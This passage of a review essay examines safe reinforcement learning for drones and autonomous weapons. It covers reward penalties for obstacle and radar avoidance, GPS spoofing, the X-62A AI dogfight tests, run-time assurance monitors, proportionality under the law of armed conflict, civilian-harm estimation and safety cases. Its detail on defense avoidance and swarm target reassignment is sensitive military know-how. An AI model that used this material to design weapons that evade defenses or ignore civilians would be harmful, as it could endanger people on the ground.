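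The measures that Yue and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues report don't include friendly fire or harm to bystanders. A researcher who wanted to include them would have to choose between counting per drone and per swarm. If each of 200 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the wrong thing and their errors are independent, at least one drone does so in about 18% of missions. If the drones always err together, there are no wrong hits in 999 missions out of 1,000, and in the remaining one all 200 drones hit the wrong thing. Both swarms average 0.2 wrong hits per mission, so a limit on that average wouldn't distinguish between them.

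## Autonomous navigation: avoiding obstacles and avoiding defenses

For a drone, staying out of radar range is mathematically nearly the same problem as staying clear of trees, as two systems from 2026 show. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* trains a civilian drone, meant for work such as inspection and rescue, to cross a simulated forest. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) trains a military drone to reach an enemy area before hostile drones detect it. This drone carries sensors and no weapons, so its mission is reconnaissance, but an attack drone would have to solve the same problem to enter the area.

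### Two penalty terms

The forest drone's cost at each step is

cost = [collision] + w · max(0, d_safe − d) / d_safe

The bracket is 1 if the drone hits something and 0 if it doesn't. d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d_safe is the clearance the designers want, and w is a weight. If d_safe is 2 meters and the drone passes 1.5 meters from a tree, the cost is 0.25w. The drone therefore incurs a cost while it can still turn away. A Lagrange multiplier sets how much the cost counts against the reward.

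Fu and Yang's penalty at each step is

penalty = a · [inside an enemy's detection range] + b · [outside the mission area] + c · [under threat for too long]

The designers fix a, b and c in advance. There is no budget and no multiplier.

Replacing the tree with a radar turns obstacle avoidance into defense avoidance, with d as the distance to the enemy and d_safe as the enemy's detection range. Fu and Yang almost make this substitution. Their general problem statement includes a threat cost that applies when the drone is too close to a threat and equals a safety distance minus the drone's actual distance from it. This is the forest drone's clearance term without the weight and the division by d_safe.

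The two terms protect different things, though. The forest drone measures distance with lidar, a laser scanner that detects any solid object nearby, so a hiker in its path would count in d just as a tree does. The clearance term would then protect the hiker, or a parked car, even though the simulation contains only cylinders. It would give the hiker no more room than a tree trunk. Fu and Yang's drone receives only its own position and speed, those of the enemy, and its destination, so a hiker below or an airliner nearby would not affect its calculations.

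Suppose the military drone can fly over empty hills, where it spends five steps inside radar coverage, or over a town just outside coverage. If it loses 10 points for each step inside coverage, it loses 50 over the hills and none over the town. If the routes are otherwise equal, the best policy is to fly over the town, where a crash could harm residents. The penalty provides own-force protection, as Yue and colleagues' penalty for radar exposure does for drones on a strike.

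### What the two tests measured

The forest is a square 40 meters wide with 100, 200 or 300 cylinders in it. A flight succeeds if the drone reaches its goal without a collision. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above.

| Method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| + a network better suited to lidar data | 87% | 70% | 66% |
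| + the cost and its multiplier | 97% | 91% | 87% |
| + training in steadily denser forests | 97% | 95% | 95% |

The separate cost accounts for the largest gain, about 20 percentage points in the two denser forests. The reward already deducts 50 points for a collision, so this gain goes beyond what that penalty achieved alone.

The budget protects the drone only weakly, however, because it limits the average cost per step. In a flight of 200 steps, a collision adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the average. If w is 1, two steps at half the desired clearance together add the same amount. A policy could therefore crash occasionally and still meet the budget by keeping well clear of obstacles the rest of the time. The results include success rates and rewards but not the measured cost, so they don't show whether the trained drone stayed within its budget.

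Fu and Yang ran 50 simulated missions for each method, with one drone against five hostile ones. Their full system reached the target area in 88% of missions and averaged 0.24 exposures to enemy detection. A standard learning method reached it in 64% of missions and averaged 1.56 exposures. Most of the reduction in exposures came from a module that predicts where the enemy will go next. Without that module, the system still averaged 1.15.

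These figures call for some caution. The paper gives success rates of 69% and 77% for two methods that don't use learning, but neither is possible with 50 missions, since each mission is worth two percentage points. It also treats exposure as a count in one place and as seconds in another. A mission counts as a success once the drone gets close enough to the target, so the 88% success rate doesn't cover the flight home.

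### Four kinds of forbidden region

An aircraft may have to avoid obstacles, radar coverage, national borders and protected sites. These differ in ways that matter for training.

| Region | How the aircraft knows where it is | What happens on entry | Whom staying out mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical obstacle | Its own sensors, or a map | A crash | The aircraft and anyone it might hit |
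| Enemy threat zone | Sensors or intelligence reports, which may be out of date | The enemy may open fire | The aircraft and any crew |
| National border | A map | Nothing physical | The neighboring country and its residents |
| Protected site, such as a hospital | A map or list that somebody keeps current | Nothing physical | The people inside |

A simulator that models collisions automatically includes obstacles, and one that models an enemy includes threat zones. But borders and hospitals don't affect a simulated flight unless someone adds a rule about them.

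A rule against crossing a border is easy to write. Fu and Yang's penalty for leaving the mission area would work as one if the area's edge followed the border, though they don't explain what the edge represents. Bagci and colleagues' closed airspace works in much the same way.

Protecting a hospital is harder, because the law of armed conflict forbids attacking a hospital, not flying past one, and a penalty based on the aircraft's position doesn't capture that difference. A drone could hit the building with a weapon released a kilometer away, or fly directly overhead and do no harm. A useful penalty would have to depend on where weapons and wreckage land. It would also need its own limit, because a hospital may lie on the route that avoids a radar. If the penalties were only combined in a weighted sum, a large enough penalty for radar exposure would send the aircraft over the hospital.

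The forest drone must avoid obstacles, Fu and Yang's drone must avoid threat zones, and both must stay within a boundary. Neither model includes hospitals or people on the ground. Two papers can't show how common this omission is in navigation research, and a mission planner could exclude protected sites before the policy runs.

### False position signals

A drone's vulnerability to sensor interference depends on how it locates the regions it must avoid. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals such as GPS, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. A spoofed drone's lidar still measures the true distance to a tree. But if the drone relies on satellite navigation and a map to stay out of a forbidden region, it can cross the real border while its calculated position is still outside. Spoofing therefore threatens the limits that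 protect other people more than it does the drone's ability to avoid what it can sense directly.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) study how to keep a drone clear of other aircraft when an attacker falsifies its data. The setting is civil air traffic, although the phrase "adversarial environments" later in the title may suggest enemy territory. Their "threat zone" is a ring of space around a moving obstacle, such as another drone, whereas Fu and Yang's threats are enemies.

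Panda and Guo first train several policies, each against a simulated opponent that partly controls the drone's actions. In flight, a selector switches among them, favoring the policy whose estimates of future reward are least distorted by the false data. In tests on 100 flights among four moving obstacles, the system had about 5% more conflict-free flights than one existing robust method and about 10% more than another. A conflict is dangerous for both aircraft, so this count measures the safety of other airspace users as well as the drone's own. However, these results come from an attack that exploits knowledge of the drone's policy. For spoofed positions, the paper reports rewards instead of conflicts.

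A follow-up, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), trains a policy on increasingly distorted data and then tests it on satellite spoofing that was not part of its training. When spoofing added a constant error to the drone's position reading, the drone completed 99–100% of its missions, compared with 20–24% for the best existing robust method. A policy with no robustness training did better than several of the robust ones, which suggests that preparing for one kind of interference may not help against another.

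The 99–100% figure measures mission success, defined as the drone arriving within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues warn against reading it as a standalone measure of collision safety. They also simulate a subtler attack that makes obstacles seem farther away than they are. Under most policies the drone still arrived, so they compare the clearance it perceives with its true clearance, which is more relevant to the risk of hitting someone.

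In both papers, the drone locates the nearest obstacle from a broadcast of the obstacle's position and speed. Enemy aircraft are unlikely to broadcast this information, so the results may not carry over to a war. Resistance to spoofing would carry over, because defenders also use spoofing to stop drones. A policy that ignores false signals protects a delivery drone from a hijacker, but it would also protect an attack drone from people defending a power station. A UK intelligence community fellowship program supported both papers.

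### Learned pilots in a real aircraft

The best-known flight tests of learned air combat use the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The software that flies it came from Air Combat Evolution, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations with varied conditions and rules of engagement, rather than from pilots' reports.

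Flights began in late 2022 with simulated opponents and weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, which it considered normal when moving from virtual to live flight.

In 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the AI progressed from defensive maneuvers to head-on engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any point but never had to during the dogfights.

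If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would struggle to recognize a mistake and turn away in that time, so much of the protection must have come from decisions made before the aircraft got so close. Pilots in practice combat follow training rules, such as a minimum altitude and a minimum distance from the opponent, and starting with defensive maneuvers gives a crew time to see whether a program follows them. Kohler reports the closest approach but not the limit set for the AI, or whether that limit was a penalty in training or a separate check in flight.

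In these tests, "safe" describes how the testing was conducted. In Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), DARPA's program manager, Ryan Hefron, says the purpose was to demonstrate that the team could "safely test these AI agents". The people at risk were the crews of the two aircraft and anyone beneath them. Officials declined to say how often the AI won. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether it avoided collisions while fighting well or by fighting too cautiously. The same problem arises in mission planning when a violation rate is reported without a deferral rate.

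The program has since moved on to harder tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aircraft as following AI commands "within user limits". In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site Internetua reported that the Air Force had planned to select three research scenarios for further X-62A tests in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and had received more than 30 proposals.

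AI now also flies standard F-16s fitted with a conversion kit. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one such F-16 was in flight testing in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the AI and can take control with a switch. The program manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. DARPA wants the work to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no safety pilot on board.

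### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance gives part of the safety pilot's job to a separate program that monitors the aircraft's state while the learned policy flies. When the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup, such as leveling the wings and climbing, and returns control to the policy once the danger has passed. The advantage is that engineers only have to show that the monitor switches early enough and that the backup works from there, without proving anything about the neural network. US Air Force F-16s already carry a system like this, which pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

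Switching early enough depends on accurate measurements. A drone that flies towards a wall at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 meters first, so the monitor has to act when the wall is 50 meters away. If a false position signal makes the wall seem 10 meters farther away than it is, a monitor that works as designed acts when the wall is only 40 meters away. The drone then has 30 meters left to brake and hits the wall at 10 meters per second.

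The monitor can itself be a learned program, which brings back some of the uncertainty it was meant to remove. In *MSMAR-RL*, Zhao, Zhao and Li train a fast drone to chase another drone among obstacles. One policy pursues, another steers the drone out of danger, and a neural network switches between them based on the danger it predicts several steps ahead. Predicting ahead matters because a fast aircraft can't turn sharply.

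The paper calls this a "zero-constraint-violation" framework, but only 81% of its test episodes were free of danger. The percentages are consistent with a test of 21 episodes, of which 17 would have been free of danger. The theoretical guarantee of zero violations holds if the danger values are exact, but a neural network only estimates them.

Handing over control still cut the time spent in danger from about 14% with the pursuit policy alone to 1% with the full system. Both caught the target in 62% of episodes, but the full system took 87 seconds instead of 49. A version with safety penalties in its reward avoided danger entirely but failed to catch the target in any episode.

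Zhao and colleagues restrict the work to civilian uses, such as intercepting unauthorized drones, although they describe the aim of such pursuit games as getting an opponent within firing range. In either case, the monitor would keep the pursuer from hitting obstacles, some of which represent buildings, but it would have no information about where the other drone would fall.

A monitor can check anything that the aircraft measures and can compare quickly with a number, such as altitude, speed, distance from another aircraft, or position relative to a line on a map. It can't determine whether a radar contact is an airliner or whether a building is occupied unless another system supplies the answer, in which case it will repeat that system's mistakes. Monitors can also conflict, for instance when the quickest turn away from a missile leads across a border.

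Much of the difficulty in flight lies in the backup action, because a fast aircraft can't simply stop. The backup for an attack is usually easy because the weapon can hold its fire, although holding fire against an incoming missile may also get people killed. But a monitor that blocked an attack whenever people were too close to the target would need information about where they were.

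## Whether civilians can be written into the model

A program would need to know more than where people are to follow the law of armed conflict. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and applying each rule requires different information.

### What the rules require a program to know

The rule of distinction in Article 48 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, points out that a building with both civilian and military uses must meet both conditions. A program would therefore need data on the building's current use, which an image of the roof may not show.

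It would also need a measure of its own uncertainty. In case of doubt, the Protocol treats a person as a civilian and a house or school as not in military use. A designer might turn this into a threshold, such as 95% confidence that a target is military. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single threshold doesn't reflect how armed forces choose targets.

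The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply it, a program would need to estimate how many people are near the target, what the weapon would do to them and their homes, and how much the attack would contribute at that point in the fighting. The same article forbids treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target for bombardment. An allocation program that groups targets to save ammunition could easily break that rule.

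Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must check targets, limit incidental harm, call off unlawful attacks, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. To follow these rules, a program would need current information, a way to stop an attack, and alternatives to compare.

The alternatives to a strike are easy to leave out of a model. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. He could lawfully have bombed the buildings, but he feared for the people nearby and saw that the enemy fire was doing little damage. He held back, and a gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. In a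 model without the gunship, holding back would mean leaving the convoy under fire.

Countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States, have similar duties. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that publishes guides to the law, says the duty to take precautions is also part of customary international law. New rules for autonomous weapons seem some way off. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that negotiations in November ended without a firm commitment.

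### A price, a cap and a ban

As an invented example, suppose a planner has two options. Option 1 has an expected military value of 8 and is expected to harm three civilians. Option 2 has an expected military value of 5.6 and is expected to harm nobody.

| Rule in the model | Score of option 1 | Score of option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No civilian term | 8 | 5.6 | Option 1 |
| Price of 0.5 per person harmed | 6.5 | 5.6 | Option 1 |
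| Price of 1 per person harmed | 5 | 5.6 | Option 2 |
| Cap of 0.5 on expected harm | Barred | 5.6 | Option 2 |
| Ban on any expected harm | Barred | 5.6 | Option 2 |

With a penalty weight of w, option 1 is worth 8 − 3w, so the choice changes once w exceeds 0.8. The penalty is part of the reward, a cap is a constraint, and a ban can be a mask. All of these rules are easy to program, but none of them is the legal test.

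A penalty for each person harmed lets military value offset civilian harm. If the military value of option 1 rose to 20, a model with a penalty of 1 per person would select it even if it harmed 14 people. In this respect the penalty resembles the legal rule of proportionality, which also tolerates more harm for a greater advantage. But the designer sets the penalty before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack.

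A fixed penalty for civilian harm can also conflict with the duty to take precautions. Suppose one target has a value of 8 and an expected harm of 3, and another has a value of 7.8 and an expected harm of 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of harm, the first target scores 7.7 and the second 7.65, so the program picks the first. That choice doubles the expected harm for about 2.6% more value, although Article 57 would favor the second target because their military advantage is so similar.

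The trade becomes more troubling when the same sum includes the safety of the attacker's own side. *HASARD* (2025), a collection of safe RL tests set in a shooting game, includes a task whose cost function counts the neutral characters killed and adds 0.04 for each point of health the player loses. Losing 25 points of health adds as much to the total as killing one neutral character. This is harmless in a game, but a weapon using such a cost function would trade civilian protection for own-force protection at a fixed rate.

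*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated autonomous weapon that weighs a force-protection score against a proportionality score and derives the weights automatically. With equal weights, an attack scoring 0.9 for force protection and 0.3 for proportionality would outrank one scoring 0.5 and 0.6. The paper assumes that the weapon's sensors and software supply reliable scores, although producing them is the hardest part of the assessment.

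A cap sets an accepted level of harm. A cap of 0.5 would allow an attack on a nearly worthless truck with an expected harm of 0.4 and forbid an attack with an expected harm of 0.6 that would stop a missile from hitting a city. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions reports that Israel raised its threshold in Gaza from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these comply with the law. The threshold alone isn't enough to determine whether they do. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of military law, includes a question about an attack expected to cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions.

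A ban suits distinction best, because no military gain can justify an attack aimed at civilians. A ban on any risk of incidental harm goes further than the law. David Deptula, a retired US general, told the magazine that planners of air strikes on Syria in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval because some targets required complete certainty of no collateral damage. CNA argues that military operations always carry some risk to civilians. A program that estimated this risk accurately would therefore never attack under such a ban.

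Whether civilian harm is excessive is a judgment about a particular attack, including the alternatives and what the commander knew. A cap on that harm can still be useful if exceeding it sends the decision to a person, as long as nobody treats staying below it as proof that an attack is lawful.

Another approach avoids assigning a weight to civilian harm. *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (Dillenburger, 2012) calculates a Pareto frontier for planned air strikes, which is the set of options whose risk to civilians can't be reduced without losing some effect on the target. Options 1 and 2 would both be on it, but an option with a value of 5 and an expected harm of 1 would not, because option 2 is better on both counts. A planner can use judgment to choose an option from the frontier, but a policy that acts by itself needs a rule for choosing one.

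### A program that labels attacks as proportional

If no fixed number defines "excessive", a program might learn the judgment from examples. Maathuis tries something close to this with a model that rates each attack's civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage as low, medium or high, and records whether it damages civilian objects. This gives 54 combinations. The program labels each one proportional or disproportional, gaining 10 points for a correct label and losing 10 for a wrong one.

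Maathuis compares two RL algorithms, SARSA and PPO, on two versions of the problem, one in which injuries are only physical and one in which they also include psychological harm.

| Algorithm | Accuracy with physical injury only | Accuracy with psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 44% | 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |

A label is correct if it agrees with rules that Maathuis supplied. In a companion paper, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis explicitly rewards a choice that "matches the expert rule". A third algorithm, Q-learning, also scores 100% there in both versions. The rules give one fixed answer for each combination, so a program with a perfect score has reproduced a table of 54 answers that existed before training began and could simply have been copied.

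The results therefore can't show that the program makes sound legal judgments. They also don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar case, because the model contains only those 54 combinations. Maathuis acknowledges that the program may have overfitted, meaning it learned its examples too closely to handle others, and suggests adding more variables and data.

SARSA's low scores may come from a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the algorithm. In the companion paper, the rules label 34 of the 54 combinations proportional when only physical injury counts. If SARSA faced the same rules, a program that always answered "proportional" would have scored 63%. SARSA's reward in training also settled at about 48 points per episode, close to PPO's 52, although a program that is right only 44% of the time should lose more points than it gains.

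Including psychological harm raises the number of disproportional combinations from 20 to 22. The person who wrote the rules decided the legal question of whether such harm should count, and the algorithms only had to learn that decision.

The model also assumes that someone has already estimated the harm and the advantage and sorted them into levels. If "medium" covered 5 to 20 deaths, attacks expected to kill 6 and 19 people would get the same label whenever the other three entries matched. One merit of the table is that it is small enough for a military lawyer to read all 54 rows and object to any of them, though this would also be true of a table made without learning.

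### Estimating the harm

Collateral damage models estimate the harm, but they differ in what they count. Dillenburger describes a simple official tool for supply drops. It takes the area where 90% of the bundles should land and adds up the ground covered by objects there, giving each square meter a weight that falls from 2 at the center to 1 at the edge. It then divides the sum by the whole area. A house of 100 square meters halfway to the edge counts as 150, which adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk if the whole area is 10,000 square meters. A lake of the same size in the same place adds the same amount. A later tool lets planners give an occupied building more weight.

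Models for weapons can be more informative. Bogdanowicz and Patel (2015) start from a given assignment of weapons to targets and calculate the probability of killing each possible number of friendly or neutral "entities". This distinguishes a likely single death from a small chance of many deaths, which an average can't do. A year later, Bogdanowicz and colleagues included collateral damage in the assignment problem. They found that the reduction in collateral damage decisively outweighed the increase in overkill.

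An RL program could also learn from such a cost. In another *HASARD* task, called "Collateral Damage", the cost is the number of neutral characters killed at each step. Training works because the game has a complete record of who is neutral and where they are. Bogdanowicz and Patel's method likewise needs the locations of everyone in the area, and this kind of information is hard to get in a war.

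CNA's 2022 proposals are mostly ways to get information about civilians. CNA suggests alerts for people entering the target area and for changes since the damage estimate, as well as software that detects when a drone has lost a combatant's vehicle and started following a civilian's. Another tool would recognize symbols such as the red cross, which operators can miss, especially through infrared cameras. Australian forces have tested symbol recognition in the field. None of these tools needs RL, but their output could be used to set a cost or a mask in an RL system.

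CNA bases the proposals on an analysis of about 2,000 real incidents. In Afghanistan, the US military assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target, but in about half the cases the people it had targeted were civilians. A model that counts only harm around the target would leave out those deaths.

The chance of such a mistake can change the choice in the earlier example. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the building in option 2 is a shelter with 40 people, and that the attack would harm all of them. The expected harm is then 2 instead of 0, and the expected military value falls to 5.32. The penalty per person harmed at which the planner switches to option 2 rises from 0.8 to 2.68, and a cap of 0.5 on expected harm rules out both options.

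Taking another look can prevent troops from mistaking civilians for enemies. CNA describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew had time to move to a different vantage point and saw from there that the two were children. A program can learn to do the same only if looking again is one of its actions and the reward makes it worthwhile. Dillenburger models a similar choice as a Markov decision process, for troops unsure whether the people they see are enemies. The best policy depends on the quality of the intelligence and the weights given to the possible outcomes.

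Some evidence suggests that protecting civilians needn't make a force less effective. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) argues that protecting them doesn't amount to restraint, since the same measures can help forces hit the right target. CNA's earlier report credits changes in procedure, based on the analysis of incidents, with a 20% reduction in civilian harm in Afghanistan within a year, though those changes didn't depend on AI.

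More recent evidence about AI is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines American strikes in Somalia around the introduction of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video and other data with AI. It found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. Maven also wasn't designed mainly to protect civilians, so its record isn't a direct test of CNA's proposals. But it is a good reason not to assume that better image analysis alone will save lives.

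Tools now exist to check for civilians near a target, but their results depend on how people set them up and what data they use. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes software from the American company Palantir that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The user chooses the search radius and most of the data sources, but the software always includes the military's global no-strike list, which can be out of date. If a search finds nothing, there may be no such buildings nearby, or the radius may have been too small or the list too old.

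### Unseen people and unreliable numbers

Adding civilians to a model could make matters worse if planners trust its numbers too much. CNA has found cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting where forces believed no civilians remained. A model that treats unseen people as absent would score an attack on such a building as harmless to civilians.

Optimization makes this error more serious because the program selects the plan with the lowest estimated harm. Suppose each of ten equally valuable plans would harm one person on average, but surveillance misses everyone in 10% of target areas. The chance that at least one plan appears harmless is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the program will choose such a plan whenever there is one. Over many attacks, the estimated harm would average 0.35 people per attack, while the true average would still be 1. The program would also tend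 to select targets in the places its sensors cover worst.

Unreliable records also make it hard to learn from results. CNA points out that forces don't use the outcomes of real attacks to correct their damage estimation models. Even a diligent force may get the outcome wrong at first. On August 29, 2021, the United States announced that a drone had hit a suicide bomber's vehicle in Kabul. About three weeks later, it acknowledged that the strike had killed ten civilians, including children. The driver was an aid worker. A learning program whose reward was based on the initial announcement would have counted the strike as a success.

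Official counts of civilian deaths depend on which deaths officials include. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon's figure for 2025 leaves out everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A program trained on that record would learn that such strikes never harm civilians, even if some of the people killed were civilians.

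Precise numbers can also come from arbitrary choices in a model. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a person and an AI system jointly assessing an operation that targets an air-defense network and could cut off civilian internet cables. During the simulation, the military advantage falls below zero, partly because the model ties it to the authority delegated within the team, and not because anything has changed at the target. A commander who saw only the curve might mistake it for information about the operation.

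These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for civilian harm, but not to leave civilians out. A reward without a civilian term still assigns civilian lives a value, namely zero. A more cautious design would treat a poorly observed area as uncertain instead of empty and use the upper end of the estimated harm. In the example with ten plans, this would remove the advantage of the places that surveillance had missed.

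### When targets change after launch

The law gives some support to the reply that people have already vetted the targets, so the program needn't consider civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli's point that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues similarly in the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022) that the drones in this swarm, made by the Emirati company Halcon, don't have to understand the law as long as commanders ensure that they operate within it. If a person has picked out a tank in an empty desert, a term for civilians in the model would change nothing.

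Vetting can fail even when the target stays the same. On February 28, 2026, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had ended its civilian protection program in 2025. The program called for mapping where civilians were in real time.

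The reply is weaker still when a system can reassign its weapons after launch. Halcon's chief executive says that the drones decide among themselves how many are needed to destroy a target. Nasu observes that this moves part of the choice of means from the planning stage to the attack. Vetting a target in advance therefore does not fully vet how it will be attacked.

Suppose a commander approves three targets, with one drone for each. One target, a radar truck beside an apartment building, has a value of 8. Each drone sent at the truck has a 0.5 chance of destroying it and is expected to harm 0.5 civilians, so the approved attack on the truck has an expected value of 4 and an expected harm of 0.5. After launch, the other two targets drive away, and the swarm sends all three drones at the truck together. The second drone adds 2 to the expected value and the third adds 1, but each adds another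 0.5 to the expected harm. The attack now has an expected value of 7 and an expected harm of 1.5. The commander approved the truck as a target, but nobody has judged whether attacking it with three drones is proportionate.

A person can't check every reassignment in advance. There are 27 ways to assign three drones to three targets, and ten billion ways to assign ten drones to ten targets. But a person can approve limits, such as one drone for the truck and an expiry time for the approval, and a mask can enforce them. The other two drones would then need somewhere harmless to go.

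Approval needs to expire because the facts can change. Roundtable remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) describe precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. The duty falls on those with the authority and the practical ability to act. If an enemy jams the radio link, the commander still has the authority but can no longer stop the drones.

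*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that military systems may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing raised a similar concern about AI targeting outpacing human checks. The problem may grow, because future loitering munitions may change their target priorities as conditions change, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

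Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what a drone should do if it loses contact or detects people near the target. Nasu writes that using a weapon that can't call off its attack may still be lawful if building in that ability isn't feasible. But a drone that can switch to another target in flight can also turn away, so its operators would find it hard to argue that calling off the attack was impossible.

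## From a simulated violation rate to an approved weapon

Before a military issues a new weapon, officials must decide whether it is safe enough and lawful to use. A violation rate from a simulator can be part of their evidence. Bagci and colleagues' HardNet-PPO, for instance, broke a limit in at most 2.5% of tests in any one scenario. But officials also need reasons to believe that the figure holds for real missions and that 2.5% is low enough.

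Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one kind of setting. Regulators often base approvals on safety cases.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case starts from a defined use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than applying one general test to every kind of vehicle. Good results in five scenarios might support a safety case for using a mission planner on similar missions, but not for using it to plan a strike on a city.

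The developers also have to list the hazards, including those outside the program. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harm and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose an air-defense program mistakes an airliner for an attacker once in 1,000 encounters, and the operator overlooks one such mistake in ten. If the two errors are independent, the system fires at an airliner once in 10,000 encounters. But an operator who sees only the radar picture that misled the program may overlook nearly every mistake, which would bring the rate close to one in 1,000. A test of the program alone would give the same result in both cases.

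Somebody must then decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. To compare a violation rate with such a limit, we need to know how many missions a force flies and how many people each violation kills. Suppose it flies 1,000 missions a year near a town of 100,000 people, and each violation kills one resident. At a violation rate of 5%, 50 residents die each year, five times Starr's limit. The rate would have to fall to 1% to meet the limit.

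Starr's figure was for power stations, and the law of armed conflict sets no such number. But the calculation starts from the harm people will accept and derives a violation rate from it, whereas papers on safe RL usually start with the rate.

Finally, the case needs evidence that the simulator resembles the real world, which usually means comparing it with live trials. Trials can show that a simulator is wrong much sooner than they can show that it is right. If a simulator predicts failures on 1% of flights and 3 of the first 20 real flights fail, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of three or more failures at that rate is only about 1 in 1,000. But 20 real flights without a failure are weak evidence that the simulator is right, because a system that fails 10% of the time would have no failures in 20 flights about one time in eight.

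### How many trials

If a system breaks a limit with probability p on every trial, the chance that it completes n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small

The table gives the number of trials for several rates. Safety integrity levels are an engineering scale for how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce this scale.

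| Rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no violations | Where a limit of this size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Safety integrity level 1, the least strict |
| 5% | 59 | Bagci and colleagues' budget |
| 1% | 299 | Safety integrity level 2 |
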